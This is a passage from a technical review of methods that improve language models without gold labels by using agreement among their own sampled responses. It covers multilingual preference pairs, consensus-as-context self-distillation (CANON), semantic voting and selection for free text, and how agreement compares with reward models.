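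| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 58.8 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 57.9 | 56.8 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 61.2 |
| Code, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.4 | 29.1 | 37.8 | 16.1 | 47.4 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| Code, Llama-3-8B | 38.9 | 32.3 | 49.1 | 42.4 | 53.3 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6 | 32.6 | 39.5 | 20.5 | 42.8 |
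| Instructions, Qwen2.5-3B | 26.2 | 28.3 | 32.9 | 21.4 | 40.4 |
| Instructions, Llama-3-8B | 44.1 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 42.7 | 55.3 |

CM-Align has the best average in every row, but its lead over MAPO in mathematics is only about one point for two of the three models. On code and instructions the lead is 3 to 11 points.

Methods often do worse as baselines in someone else's paper than in their own, and the difference is large for LIDR. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B over two rounds, sampling new responses from the improved model for the second, and report a gain of 13.9 points on MGSM. In the comparison above, the same model lost more than three points. MAPO's published results come from three rounds of training. In one result, a 7B mathematics model went from 41.2% to 57.4% on MSVAMP, a test in ten languages. Zhang and colleagues ran only one round to save time, so their table cannot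 show which method would be ahead after several.

### What happens in English

The averages don't show how English differed from the other languages. In instruction following, Llama-3.2-3B's English win rate fell from 64.08% to 63.14%, while its Chinese win rate rose from 14.65% to 29.18%. The other two models gained 3.1 and 1.7 points in English. In English mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.8 points and the other two models each lost 0.8 points, or two problems.

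English instruction following is the cleaner test of whether typical responses are better, because a model can improve in Chinese by imitating its stronger English responses but in English has only its own typical responses to learn from. The effect in English was small and mixed. LIDR did much better there, with win rates of 63% to 73% for the three models, but it badly hurt performance in most of the other languages.

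### How accurate were the pairs?

Zhang and colleagues used gold labels to check the mathematics pairs, counting a pair as accurate if the chosen response was right and the rejected one was wrong. For CM-Align, 91.67% of pairs were accurate with Llama-3.2-3B, 89.16% with Qwen2.5-3B and 78.85% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 7% to 17% of MAPO's pairs and 15% to 20% of LIDR's.

When a model solves most problems, two of its responses are often both right, and the definition counts such a pair as inaccurate. The low figures for MAPO and LIDR therefore don't mean that these methods usually prefer wrong answers. CM-Align avoids pairs in which both responses are right because its chosen and rejected responses must give different numbers. Pair accuracy is also a poor guide to training results. For Qwen2.5-3B, CM-Align's pairs were about seven times as likely to be accurate as MAPO's, yet the model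 trained with CM-Align scored 60.7% and the one trained with MAPO scored 60.0%.

The remaining 8% to 21% of CM-Align's pairs are inaccurate because their reference answers are wrong. If the reference answer is right, a response that matches it is right and one that doesn't is wrong, so the pair is accurate. In every inaccurate pair, the chosen response therefore gives the same wrong number as the reference.

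Choosing a suitable measure mattered more than choosing a good reference. When Zhang and colleagues kept the voted English reference but built the mathematics pairs with embedding similarity, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell from 65.12% to 57.76%, about a point below the untrained model's. This is probably because, as the encoder tests showed, two solutions to one problem have similar embeddings whether or not their numbers agree. On code, the same change lowered the result from 47.39% to 35.10%, still above the starting point.

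Without gold labels, CM-Align also beat two fine-tuning methods that use them. On MGSM, Llama-3.2-3B scored 65.1% with CM-Align, 62.6% when fine-tuned on correct solutions translated by GPT-4o, and 62.3% when fine-tuned on its own correct responses. CM-Align also came first for the other two models. Both fine-tuning methods give the model only responses to imitate, so contrasting the chosen response with a rejected one may help more here than guaranteeing that the chosen one is correct.

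### Small models, and English as the standard

All three models are small by current standards, at 3 to 8 billion weights. Larger models may have less to gain if they perform almost as well in other languages as in English. Zhang and colleagues showed that a reference chosen by agreement beats a random one, but they did not compare it with one chosen by a reward model, so another selection method might work better.

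Better responses helped more than better references did. Llama-3.2-3B reached 65.8% with gold references and its own responses. When larger mathematics models generated the responses, it reached 68.3% with a 7B generator and 67.8% with a 72B one, but it was then learning from a stronger model rather than only from itself.

An independent comparison suggests that the type of question also matters. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs using a model's English answers as the reference, without selecting among sampled English responses. Whenever the English answer differed from the model's answer in another language, they translated the English answer and marked it as chosen. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 13.4 points at completing factual statements but lost 11.3 and 12.6 points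 on two multiple-choice tests. They suggest that an option letter alone carries too little meaning for this kind of training. Training on factual statements also barely changed multiple-choice results, so the gains may not extend far beyond the type of task used in training.

Taking the vote across languages is an alternative to relying on English. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reward a response either for an answer that is common in English or for one that is common across all the languages together. A wider vote isn't necessarily better. In Qi and colleagues' test of a method that votes across languages, the winning answer was right only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the task, and accuracy hardly improved.

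Some questions have different right answers in different places. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip in a restaurant. The usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese, so an English anchor would mark the Japanese response closest to "yes" as chosen.

### CANON: the agreed solution as context

With preference pairs, an agreed solution helps to rank other responses, but the training signal doesn't indicate where a rejected response went wrong. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, use the solution to produce a signal at every token. Their method, CANON, is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities of another (the teacher). In CANON, both start as the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has the agreed solution in its prompt.

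1. The model samples 32 responses to a problem at a temperature of 1, and software finds the majority answer.
2. Among the responses with that answer, the software takes the one with the highest average log-probability per token. This is the agreed solution.
3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the problem together with the agreed solution, which the prompt presents as correct.
4. The teacher writes nothing. Software runs it over each of the 32 responses and records, at every position, the probabilities it gives to all possible next tokens.
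5. The student receives only the problem and the same response up to that position. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

Like DPO's reference model, the teacher is frozen, but it also serves as the training target. Freezing it was necessary. When the teacher shared its weights with the student, the training loss reached zero within five steps, and the resulting model solved no problems.

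For each problem, the loss averages the difference between the two sets of probabilities over the positions in a response, and then over all *N* responses:

$$\ell_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_{i,t}\,\|\,q_{i,t}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_N}{N}$$

Here *T_i* is the number of tokens in response *i*, *p_{i,t}* stands for the student's probabilities for its token *t*, and *q_{i,t}* for the teacher's. *D*_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, *m*:

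$$D_{\text{JS}}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}$$

The sums run over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the student and teacher give every token the same probability, and it is at most log 2, about 0.69.

The restaurant bill in the earlier example includes a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees. Suppose a response has reached the words "the food costs $", and the student gives 80 a probability of 0.6 and 90 a probability of 0.4. The teacher, with a correct solution in its prompt, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 0.15, and training shifts the student towards 90 at the point where a response would otherwise leave out the appetizer. A majority-vote reward would only mark the whole response as wrong.

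### CANON against other methods

Gkountouras and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They trained it on the 83 problems of AMC 2023, a high-school mathematics competition, without using the answers, and then tested it on the same problems. That test is relevant to someone who has a batch of questions to answer and can train on them first, but it can't show that the model has improved in general. So they also tested the trained models on AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

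The fine-tuning method in the table comes from Huang and colleagues, and ScPO is Prasad and colleagues' preference method. TTRL and SCRL (from *What If Consensus Lies?*) are reinforcement learning methods that turn the vote into a reward. GRPO is reinforcement learning with gold labels. Scores are the average share of correct responses among 32 samples per question.

| Method | Gold labels | GPU-hours | AMC 2023 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) |
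|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0 | 66.0 | 32.5 | 43.9 |
| ScPO | no | 1.0 | 66.4 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on agreed responses | no | 1.4 | 66.5 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| TTRL | no | 8.1 | 70.3 | 36.7 | 45.0 |
| SCRL | no | 9.8 | 71.0 | 37.3 | 45.0 |
| CANON | no | 1.2 | 76.5 | 39.5 | 48.9 |
| Distillation from gold-checked solutions | yes | 1.2 | 76.9 | 40.4 | 49.9 |
| GRPO, 180 steps | yes | 19.2 | 79.6 | 39.7 | 47.6 |

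CANON scored 6.2 points higher than TTRL on AMC (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.9) and used about a seventh of the computing time. EMPO and TTRL-Guard, two other reinforcement learning methods that don't use labels, scored 69.6% and 70.5%. GRPO scored 3.1 points higher than CANON, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The ScPO result is weak evidence about preference pairs in general, because the method had only 12 pairs to train on. Of the 83 questions, 44 had unanimous answers and 27 fell short of the required vote share. A developer with thousands of questions would not have this shortage of pairs. Still, the experiment shows that methods based on pairs need many more questions than CANON, which can use a question even when all the responses agree.

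The comparison with gold-checked solutions is the closest, because only the solution in the teacher's prompt differs. Gkountouras and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per problem to find a correct one. They found none for eight AMC problems, so they gave the teacher the agreed solution instead. The 0.4-point difference on AMC has an interval from −2.3 to 3.4, so the data don't show which method is better there.

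Gold labels mattered much more on GPQA. When the model trained on the GPQA questions themselves, CANON reached 54.6% and the gold-checked version 62.5%, a clear difference. The agreed solution in the teacher's prompt was wrong far more often on GPQA, because the majority answer before training was right on only 62.1% of the GPQA questions, compared with 83.1% of the AMC problems. Across 1,493 question-level results from three models, the change in accuracy also depended on whether the majority answer was right. Accuracy rose most, by 21.5 points, where the majority answer was right but had less than half of the votes. It fell by 3.0 points where the majority answer was wrong and had at least half of the votes, though there were only 41 such cases.

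The method improved 34 of 35 scores across seven models and five tests when models trained on each test's own questions. In a separate run, training on 339 mixed mathematics problems raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 32.5% to 41.7%, compared with 39.4% for TTRL and 42.4% with gold-checked solutions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of this size between methods could be noise.

### Why the full solution helps

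Gkountouras and colleagues also varied the contents of the teacher's prompt while keeping everything else the same. With a placeholder instead of a solution, accuracy on AMC was 66.6%, almost the same as before training. The majority answer alone gave 69.5%, and an agreed solution to a different problem gave 69.9%, so a bare answer helped no more than an irrelevant solution in the right format. The full agreed solution gave 76.5%, so most of the gain depends on the solution's reasoning about the problem at hand.

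How the model learns from the solution also matters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same agreed solutions raised accuracy to only 67.4%. Leaving out the responses that disagreed with the majority lowered CANON's result to 73.0%. Leaving out problems whose majority answer had less than half of the votes lowered it to 72.1%, probably because many of those answers were right and these were the problems where the model had the most to gain.

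### A second test, with room for longer answers

Other groups arrived at similar methods within weeks. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) also gives the teacher a solution with the majority answer, and accepts a problem if at least two responses agree. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, sample eight responses and require at least half to share the majority answer. They put the longest solution with that answer in the teacher's prompt, and train the student only on responses with a different answer.

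Li and colleagues trained on problems from a set of 30,000 and tested on five sets of mathematics problems. Without step-by-step "thinking", Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 41.0% to 49.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 43.6% to 54.3%. With TTRL, they reached 41.8% and 43.5%. When Li and colleagues checked 64 of the training problems, 86.7% of the pseudo-labels were right. As in CANON, a stricter vote gave worse results. Qwen3-8B scored 44.4% when the vote required 90% agreement and 58.6% when it required 30%.

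Li and colleagues' method beat distillation from gold solutions by 3.2 and 2.3 points. This doesn't show that agreed solutions are better than correct ones, because the gold-solution version also trained on only one response per problem, and on shorter responses. They also report the best of several checkpoints for both methods, which inflates both results, and they have not yet repeated the runs to measure chance variation.

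Li and colleagues' results suggest caution about the size of CANON's gains. Gkountouras and colleagues cut every response off at 4,608 tokens, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved 32.5% of AIME 2024 before any training. Li and colleagues allowed about 38,000 tokens, and the same model started at 66.7%. Their training then raised its average over the five tests by only 1.8 points, from 67.0% to 68.8%. Much of CANON's gain on this model may therefore have come from teaching it to reach an answer before the cut-off. CANON could teach this because every agreed solution finished in time, and a teacher with a finished solution in its prompt may favor shorter solutions.

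Length cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B gained 8.5 points even with the long limit. Models that already reason at length gained less. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B rose from 74.9% to 77.1% and Qwen3-8B from 76.1% to 78.0%.

Both methods need a final answer that software can extract and count. For free text, Gkountouras and colleagues suggest replacing the vote with a choice of the response most similar, on average, to the others, but they leave that experiment to future work.

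## Does agreement work on free text, where answers cannot be counted?

An exact-match vote needs responses that repeat. Thirty solutions to an arithmetic problem may contain only four different numbers, but thirty translations of a long sentence will usually be thirty different strings with one vote each. Good summaries can also differ in the facts they include, and sound advice can differ in what it recommends. Exact matching can be difficult even when answers are only a few words long. To hold a vote on HotpotQA, a set of questions with short written answers, *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) counts the stretches of text that several responses share.

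Instead of counting answers, developers have tried comparing embeddings, asking a language model to name the most consistent response, and ranking responses with an automatic quality metric. All three methods have improved translations or summaries. On open-ended requests, the gains are mostly small, and performance fell in some experiments.

### Semantic voting

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, replace exact matches with average embedding similarity and turn the scores into preference pairs. Their procedure has six steps:

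1. Sample 64 responses to each input at a temperature of 0.7, and discard those that ignore the requested answer format.
2. Turn each remaining answer into an embedding with SimCSE, a small sentence encoder.
3. Group the embeddings by density-based clustering, which finds regions where many points lie close together and leaves isolated points out. A cluster needs at least five answers.
4. Keep the largest cluster and discard the other answers.
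5. Score each answer in the cluster by its average cosine similarity to the rest of the cluster.
6. Mark the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and train with DPO.

Clustering removes outliers before scoring, so the rejected answer is the least typical member of the main group.

Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models on translating four languages into English and on summarizing news articles and medical papers. They compared semantic voting with two methods in which the model evaluates itself. In self-judging, Yuan and colleagues' method, the model scores its own responses. Entropy minimization prefers the responses the model was most confident in, measured by how concentrated its token probabilities were. Both methods also use the best and worst responses as a DPO pair.

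In the table, translation scores are BLEU averaged over the four languages, and summary scores are ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail news articles. Both metrics measure word overlap with a human-written text.

| Task and model | Before | Self-judging | Entropy minimization | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Llama-1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Translation, Llama-3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
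| Translation, Llama-8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |
| Translation, Qwen-1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Translation, Qwen-3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Translation, Qwen-7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries, Llama-1B | 16.9 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| News summaries, Llama-3B | 7.2 | 0.2 | 20.7 | 9.2 |
| News summaries, Llama-8B | 20.7 | 0.1 | 23.2 | 20.7 |
| News summaries, Qwen-1.5B | 13.5 | 13.5 | 1.6 | 13.7 |
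| News summaries, Qwen-7B | 16.4 | 7.5 | 17.7 | 20.7 |

Qwen-3B has no row for summaries because it produced no valid ones before training.

Semantic voting's main advantage is that it never failed badly. Across all tasks and both metrics for each, it raised 64 of 66 scores, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.1. The self-evaluation methods sometimes ruined a model. Entropy minimization cut Llama-8B's BLEU score on German from 20.2 to zero, and self-judging cut its ROUGE-L score on news from 20.7 to 0.1.

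With Llama-3B, however, entropy minimization scored higher than semantic voting on BLEU in all four languages and on ROUGE-L for news summaries (20.69 against 9.18). Formatting may explain much of the gap on summaries. Before training, Llama-3B scored 7.23, well below the smaller Llama-1B, probably because the scoring software could not extract many of its summaries. Training a model to put its summary in the right place more often would raise its score even if its summaries were no better.

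The strongest model, Llama-8B, gained least, improving by about half a BLEU point in translation and by 0.04 points on news summaries. Jiang and colleagues tested the models on the same inputs they had trained on, though the training did not include the human-written answers. On older translation test sets that were new to the models, Qwen-1.5B still improved from 18.6 to 20.9 BLEU on average and Llama-1B from 7.3 to 8.2, although Llama-1B got worse at French.

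With semantic voting, scoring the responses and building the pairs took 0.1% to 5% of the time that the self-evaluation methods needed, and this time does not grow with the size of the model being trained. All three methods still have to sample 64 responses per input and run DPO.

### Reversed pairs, clusters and rewards

Some language models improve even when they train on meaningless rewards, possibly because training brings out abilities they already had. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Training on the reversed pairs nearly always left the model worse than before, and the damage was greatest where the original pairs had helped most. So on these tasks, the most typical answer in the main cluster tends to be better than the least typical one. Showing that it is also better than an average answer would require a comparison with randomly chosen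 answers.

They also tried skipping the similarity scores, taking the chosen answer from the largest cluster and the rejected one from the smallest, and performance dropped sharply. Skipping the clustering instead made no difference to Qwen-1.5B, or even helped slightly, but it consistently hurt Llama-1B, which produces more off-topic answers. Llama-1B was also more sensitive to the choice of encoder. Its average BLEU score rose from 3.6 before training to 5.1 with SimCSE, but was 3.5 with DeBERTa-v3. For Qwen-1.5B, three encoders gave nearly the same result.

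Semantic voting can also supply a reward for every response instead of one pair per input. Jiang and colleagues tried this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt. Results were competitive on average but varied noticeably from run to run. A method that rewards each response by the size of its cluster was much more stable. Jiang and colleagues attribute the instability to the fine-grained scores, which rank every response above or below every other. Many of those rankings are wrong, and training on only the top and bottom responses avoids most of them.

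### Selection without training

A simpler test, which needs no training, compares the response chosen by agreement with one chosen at random. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, cluster the embeddings of up to 256 responses and select the response nearest the center of the largest cluster. Compared with random selection, this raised accuracy on mathematics by up to 17 points but improved news summaries by only about one ROUGE-1 point. They suggest that the gain on summaries was small because the summaries resembled one another more closely, and because ROUGE may give too little credit to good paraphrases.

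Embeddings did worse on general instructions. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 responses to each prompt from five Llama chat models and tried several similarity measures. Selection by embedding similarity lowered the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 1.4 points compared with greedy decoding. Selection by word overlap raised it by 1.3 points, and BERTScore, which compares individual tokens in context, raised it by 1.5. They suspect that the embedding encoders, trained to tell passages apart at a high level, miss finer differences between responses to the same prompt.

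Selecting by word overlap also works for summaries. Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, connect responses that share words and short phrases, repeatedly split off the weakly connected ones, and select the most central response that remains. With 16 summaries per article, this method raised a Llama model's ROUGE-1 score from 34.0 to 35.8, while a language model judge raised it to 34.5. But ROUGE also counts shared words, so it may favor a method that selects by them. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this problem metric interference and repeats an earlier warning against evaluating translations with the metric used to select them.

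### When the responses hardly differ

Agreement can improve on a single response only if the responses differ in quality. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, measured this difference for three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion weights. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, clustered their embeddings and selected the most central response in the largest cluster. On 50 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points, depending on the model. On 120 open-ended prompts, such as requests for ideas or creative writing, GPT-4o-mini scored the responses on a ten-point scale, and the largest gain was 0.30 points.

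The cause was the similarity of the responses, not a weak selection method, since leaving out the clustering changed almost nothing. For a typical open-ended prompt, 97% of the responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell into one cluster, compared with 38% for the base version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100%, though on only 20 prompts. Instruction tuning is therefore a more likely cause of the similarity than small model size, but tuning also made the model more competent, and the comparison cannot separate that gain from the loss of variety.

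Raising the temperature did not help. At a temperature of 1.5, a single response from the 3B model scored 0.81 points lower than at 1.0, and voting recovered only 0.17 points. A voted response at 1.5 was thus 0.64 points worse than a single response at 1.0.

These results concern selection, but they matter for training too. If nearly all the responses have the same content, the chosen and rejected ones will differ mainly in wording, and DPO will mainly teach wording. Training on such pairs can also make both responses less likely, a problem that Razin and colleagues linked to similar responses. Translation is more promising because the source text constrains the content, and a weak model's samples differ partly in their mistakes.

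### Asking a language model for the consensus

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that works without a similarity measure or an extractable answer. All the responses go into one prompt, and the model is asked to choose the most consistent one. This can work when the answers are lists and no two lists match, because the model can pick the list whose items appear most often in the others.

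With eight responses per question from Google's PaLM 2-L, the method nearly matched ordinary voting on GSM8K, scoring 90.2% against 90.4%. It also raised PaLM 2-L's ROUGE-1 score on summaries of government reports from 38.8 with greedy decoding to 40.2. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% to 67.7%.

A language model that compares responses may favor certain positions in the prompt. Chen and colleagues shuffled the responses five times and found that the scores barely changed. This does not rule out position bias, because a model that always picked the first response would also have a stable average score, equal to that of random selection. The method did better than random selection, so position cannot explain all its choices, but it could still explain some. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot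 Examples* found signs of position bias in the responses that GPT-4o-mini selected.

More responses do not always help. In Chen and colleagues' tests, summaries of television episodes stopped improving after five responses, and accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16. Ontalvilla and colleagues found a similar decline on programming problems with Llama, from 70.0% with eight responses to 67.5% with 128. The prompt also has to hold every response, so fewer fit when they are long.

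Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, avoid the long prompt. They add six special tokens to the end of each response and use the model's internal representation of those tokens as an embedding. Training changes only the special tokens, so that responses with the same answer get similar embeddings. The method then scores each response by

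$$w_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(S_{ij}/0.5\big)$$

where *N* is the number of responses and *S_ij* is the cosine similarity between responses *i* and *j*. The exponential gives close matches extra weight, which brings the score nearer to a vote. In the earlier example with two identical responses and three loosely similar ones, a plain average favored the loose group. This formula favors the identical pair, by 2.97 to 2.77.

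Oh and Lee measured how often each method selects a response that belongs to the true majority. For long answers, they used GPT-4.1 to identify the majority among ten responses. Averaged over three models and three tasks, a response chosen at random belonged to the majority 76% of the time. Chen and colleagues' method, which asks a language model for the most consistent response, did only slightly better at 80%, while Oh and Lee's method reached 92%. Oh and Lee's method added less than 1% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for the long prompt that Chen and colleagues' method uses.

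Finding the majority more reliably did not always give better answers. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.3-70B was truthful in 48.0% of single responses, 48.8% of those selected by Oh and Lee's method and 50.6% of those the model itself selected. Oh and Lee attribute the model's advantage in such cases to its own reasoning about which response is right. Some of the benefit of Chen and colleagues' method may therefore come from the model judging which response is right rather than from finding the majority.

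### Ranking translations with a metric

Translation has automatic metrics for comparing one translation with another, so it was a natural place to train on minimum Bayes risk rankings, which rank each sampled translation by its average similarity to the others under such a metric. In 2023, Yang and colleagues experimented with pairs ranked this way using the metric BLEURT. They wanted a model that would translate as well in one attempt as the original model did when it selected among many samples.

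Yang and colleagues largely succeeded. On Chinese-to-English translation, one model's BLEURT score rose from 60.3 to 63.9, slightly above the 63.4 that the original model reached by selecting among 32 translations. Because they also used BLEURT to rank the training pairs, COMET is the better check. The COMET score rose from 77.0 to 78.7, a smaller gain but still larger than the gain from selection. They collected no human ratings and relied on earlier research in which people preferred translations selected with BLEURT.

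The choice of pairs mattered in the same way as in semantic voting. Pairing the best translation with the worst gave BLEURT scores of 63.3 to 63.9. Pairing each translation with the next one in the ranking gave 62.5 with eight samples and 60.4 with 32, barely above the untrained model's 59.6. Adjacent translations differ little, and the metric often puts them in the wrong order.

The gains also depended on whether selection found better translations than the model usually produced. On a French–English test, selection improved COMET little or not at all for a model that had already trained on human translations. After DPO on its own ranked translations, that model's French-to-English COMET score fell from 86.6 to 83.4.

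Wu and colleagues extended the approach to general instructions in 2024. They used Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to grade responses, to score each response from 1 to 5 with each of the other responses in turn as the reference. With 30 responses, this takes 870 comparisons per prompt. Using the scores only to select a response raised the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 3.6 points, more than twice the gain from word overlap. Training Llama-2-13B with DPO on pairs from the grader's rankings raised its win rate with greedy decoding by 7.1 points. But the scores don't measure agreement alone, because they also depend on the grader's training in what makes a response good.

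### Several valid answers

Eikema and colleagues experimented with sentences, paragraphs, lists and tables, and found that when a prompt allows several types of answer, the response most similar to the full set is often not the best of its own type. They also ranked the responses of one type by similarity to the full set and by similarity to their own type. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.08 with BERTScore and 0.14 with BLEURT, where 1 would mean the same order.

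When a sample mixes lists, paragraphs and tables, the order of two lists in the ranking may depend more on how closely each resembles the paragraphs and tables than on which is the better list. This is a serious problem for preference training, which takes both responses in a pair from such a ranking. Eikema and colleagues trained an encoder on responses with known types and used it to cluster responses by type before ranking them. This raised the share of winning responses that were the best of their type by 37 percentage points with BERTScore and 28 with BLEURT. On MT-Bench's single-turn questions, the same clustering raised the win rate from 76.3% to 80.0%.

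Clustering cannot determine which kind of answer should be the reference. If 35 of 64 responses advise a patient to have an operation and 29 advise waiting, keeping the largest cluster removes the advice to wait. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that on questions where reasonable people differ, consensus selection systematically discards the minority view and gives the user no sign of it. They did not measure the effect, and the responses they sampled were already too uniform to show it. Jiang and colleagues tested training only on translations and summaries, where reasonable people have less room to disagree.

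### Typical answers and better ones

Jinnai and colleagues confirmed experimentally that agreement favors typical responses. Whether this lowers quality depends on the task. In mathematics, Ontalvilla and colleagues found that when they sampled many responses, the one farthest from the center was nearly 20 points less accurate than a random one. They did not repeat the comparison for summaries.

When Chen and colleagues asked the model for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on government reports and from 31.7 to 33.0 on television episodes. Part of this gain could reflect length, since longer summaries may have more chances to match the reference. Still, a detail that appears in only one response lowers that response's similarity to the others, even if the detail is correct and useful.

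Training results suggest the same risk when a good answer depends on the individual user. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, used Chen and colleagues' method as a training reward for Qwen3.5-9B. Scores rose by 1.5 points on questions about people's intentions and by 2.0 on judging sentiment, but fell by 3.3 on recognizing humor. They also fell from 44.7% to 41.4% on PrefEval, which tests whether a model respects preferences a user has expressed. This may be because the typical response ignores the preference.

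Ong and colleagues' own method reached 75.4% on PrefEval without gold labels. For each pair of different answers, a frozen copy of the model writes tests that would favor one over the other, such as whether a speaker's tone contradicts their words, and checks them against the input. An answer's score does not depend on how many responses gave it. The large difference suggests that the base model could recognize evidence in the conversation that a consensus among its responses did not reflect.

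None of these studies asked people to pick the best response in each sample and then counted how often agreement missed it, so we don't know how much quality is lost by discarding rare answers in free text. Ahmed and Elafifi's results suggest that the loss may be small for small models, since the settings that produced more varied responses also produced worse ones. It could be larger for a stronger model whose unusual responses are good. None of the training experiments measured whether the models' wording became more generic. CM-Align's effect on English instructions was small and mixed, which gives little reason to expect that typical responses are good training targets there.

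### Style mistaken for content

An embedding of a whole response reflects its layout and phrasing as well as its content. In Ahmed and Elafifi's example, all 64 responses to the prompt "Should I buy a horse?" opened in the same way but listed different factors to consider, and 98% of them fell into one cluster. They therefore treat their cluster sizes as an upper bound on how similar the content was. An agreement score has the same weakness, because a response can score well by following the usual template, whatever factors it lists.

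The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where the final answer shows whether two responses agree. Ontalvilla and colleagues selected solutions by comparing the embeddings of either full solutions or final answers alone. Comparing full solutions consistently gave lower accuracy, which they attribute to differences in wording and in how the reasoning was organized. Wu and colleagues found that embedding similarity also generally selected longer responses, which may be why it lowered scores on a benchmark that corrects for length.

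Training the encoder can reduce the problem. In Oh and Lee's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a standard sentence encoder selected correct solutions to 43.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. After they trained it to place responses with the same answer close together, the encoder selected correct solutions to 50.4%, near the 52.5% achieved by an exact-match vote. On free-form TruthfulQA answers, the same training raised truthfulness only from 42.7% to 43.1%. Their training labels came from questions with short answers, where software can check which responses agree. For advice or essays, someone would first have to decide what counts as the same answer.

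## Does agreement choose better than a reward model?

A developer without gold labels can also use a reward model to choose responses. The usual method, best-of-*N* selection, samples *N* responses to a question, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Agreement often chooses better than a reward model on mathematics, where most of the tests have been done. But a strong enough outside checker chooses better than agreement, and adding a reward model's scores to a vote usually improves the vote.

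### What each method knows

A reward model learns from human comparisons or gold labels, so it holds information that the model in training may lack. It scores each response separately, so a correct response can win even if no other response agrees with it. But its scores also reflect accidental patterns in its training data, such as a preference for longer responses, and may be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

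Selection by agreement uses only the sampled responses. It has no training data of its own, so its only learned biases are those of the model and the similarity measure. For the same reason, it cannot favor a correct answer that only a minority of the responses give.

No selection method can help when every response is wrong. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) used three open reasoning models to sample 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would have corrected fewer than half of those errors.

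### How ScPO builds and weights its pairs

The most direct comparison for preference training comes from Prasad and colleagues, whose method, ScPO, builds DPO pairs from votes. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. Sample *k* responses. For mathematics, *k* is 8.
2. Count the votes for each response. The vote function *V*(*y*) is the number of responses, including *y* itself, that end in the same final answer as *y*.
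3. Mark a response with the most votes as chosen and one with the fewest as rejected. If several responses share the answer, pick one of them at random.
4. Drop the problem if the chosen answer has fewer than τ votes. In the first round on mathematics, τ is half of *k*.

Each remaining pair has a weight equal to its vote margin as a share of all the votes:

$$w(x)=\frac{V(y_w)-V(y_l)}{k},\qquad \mathcal{L}=w(x)\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}\big)$$

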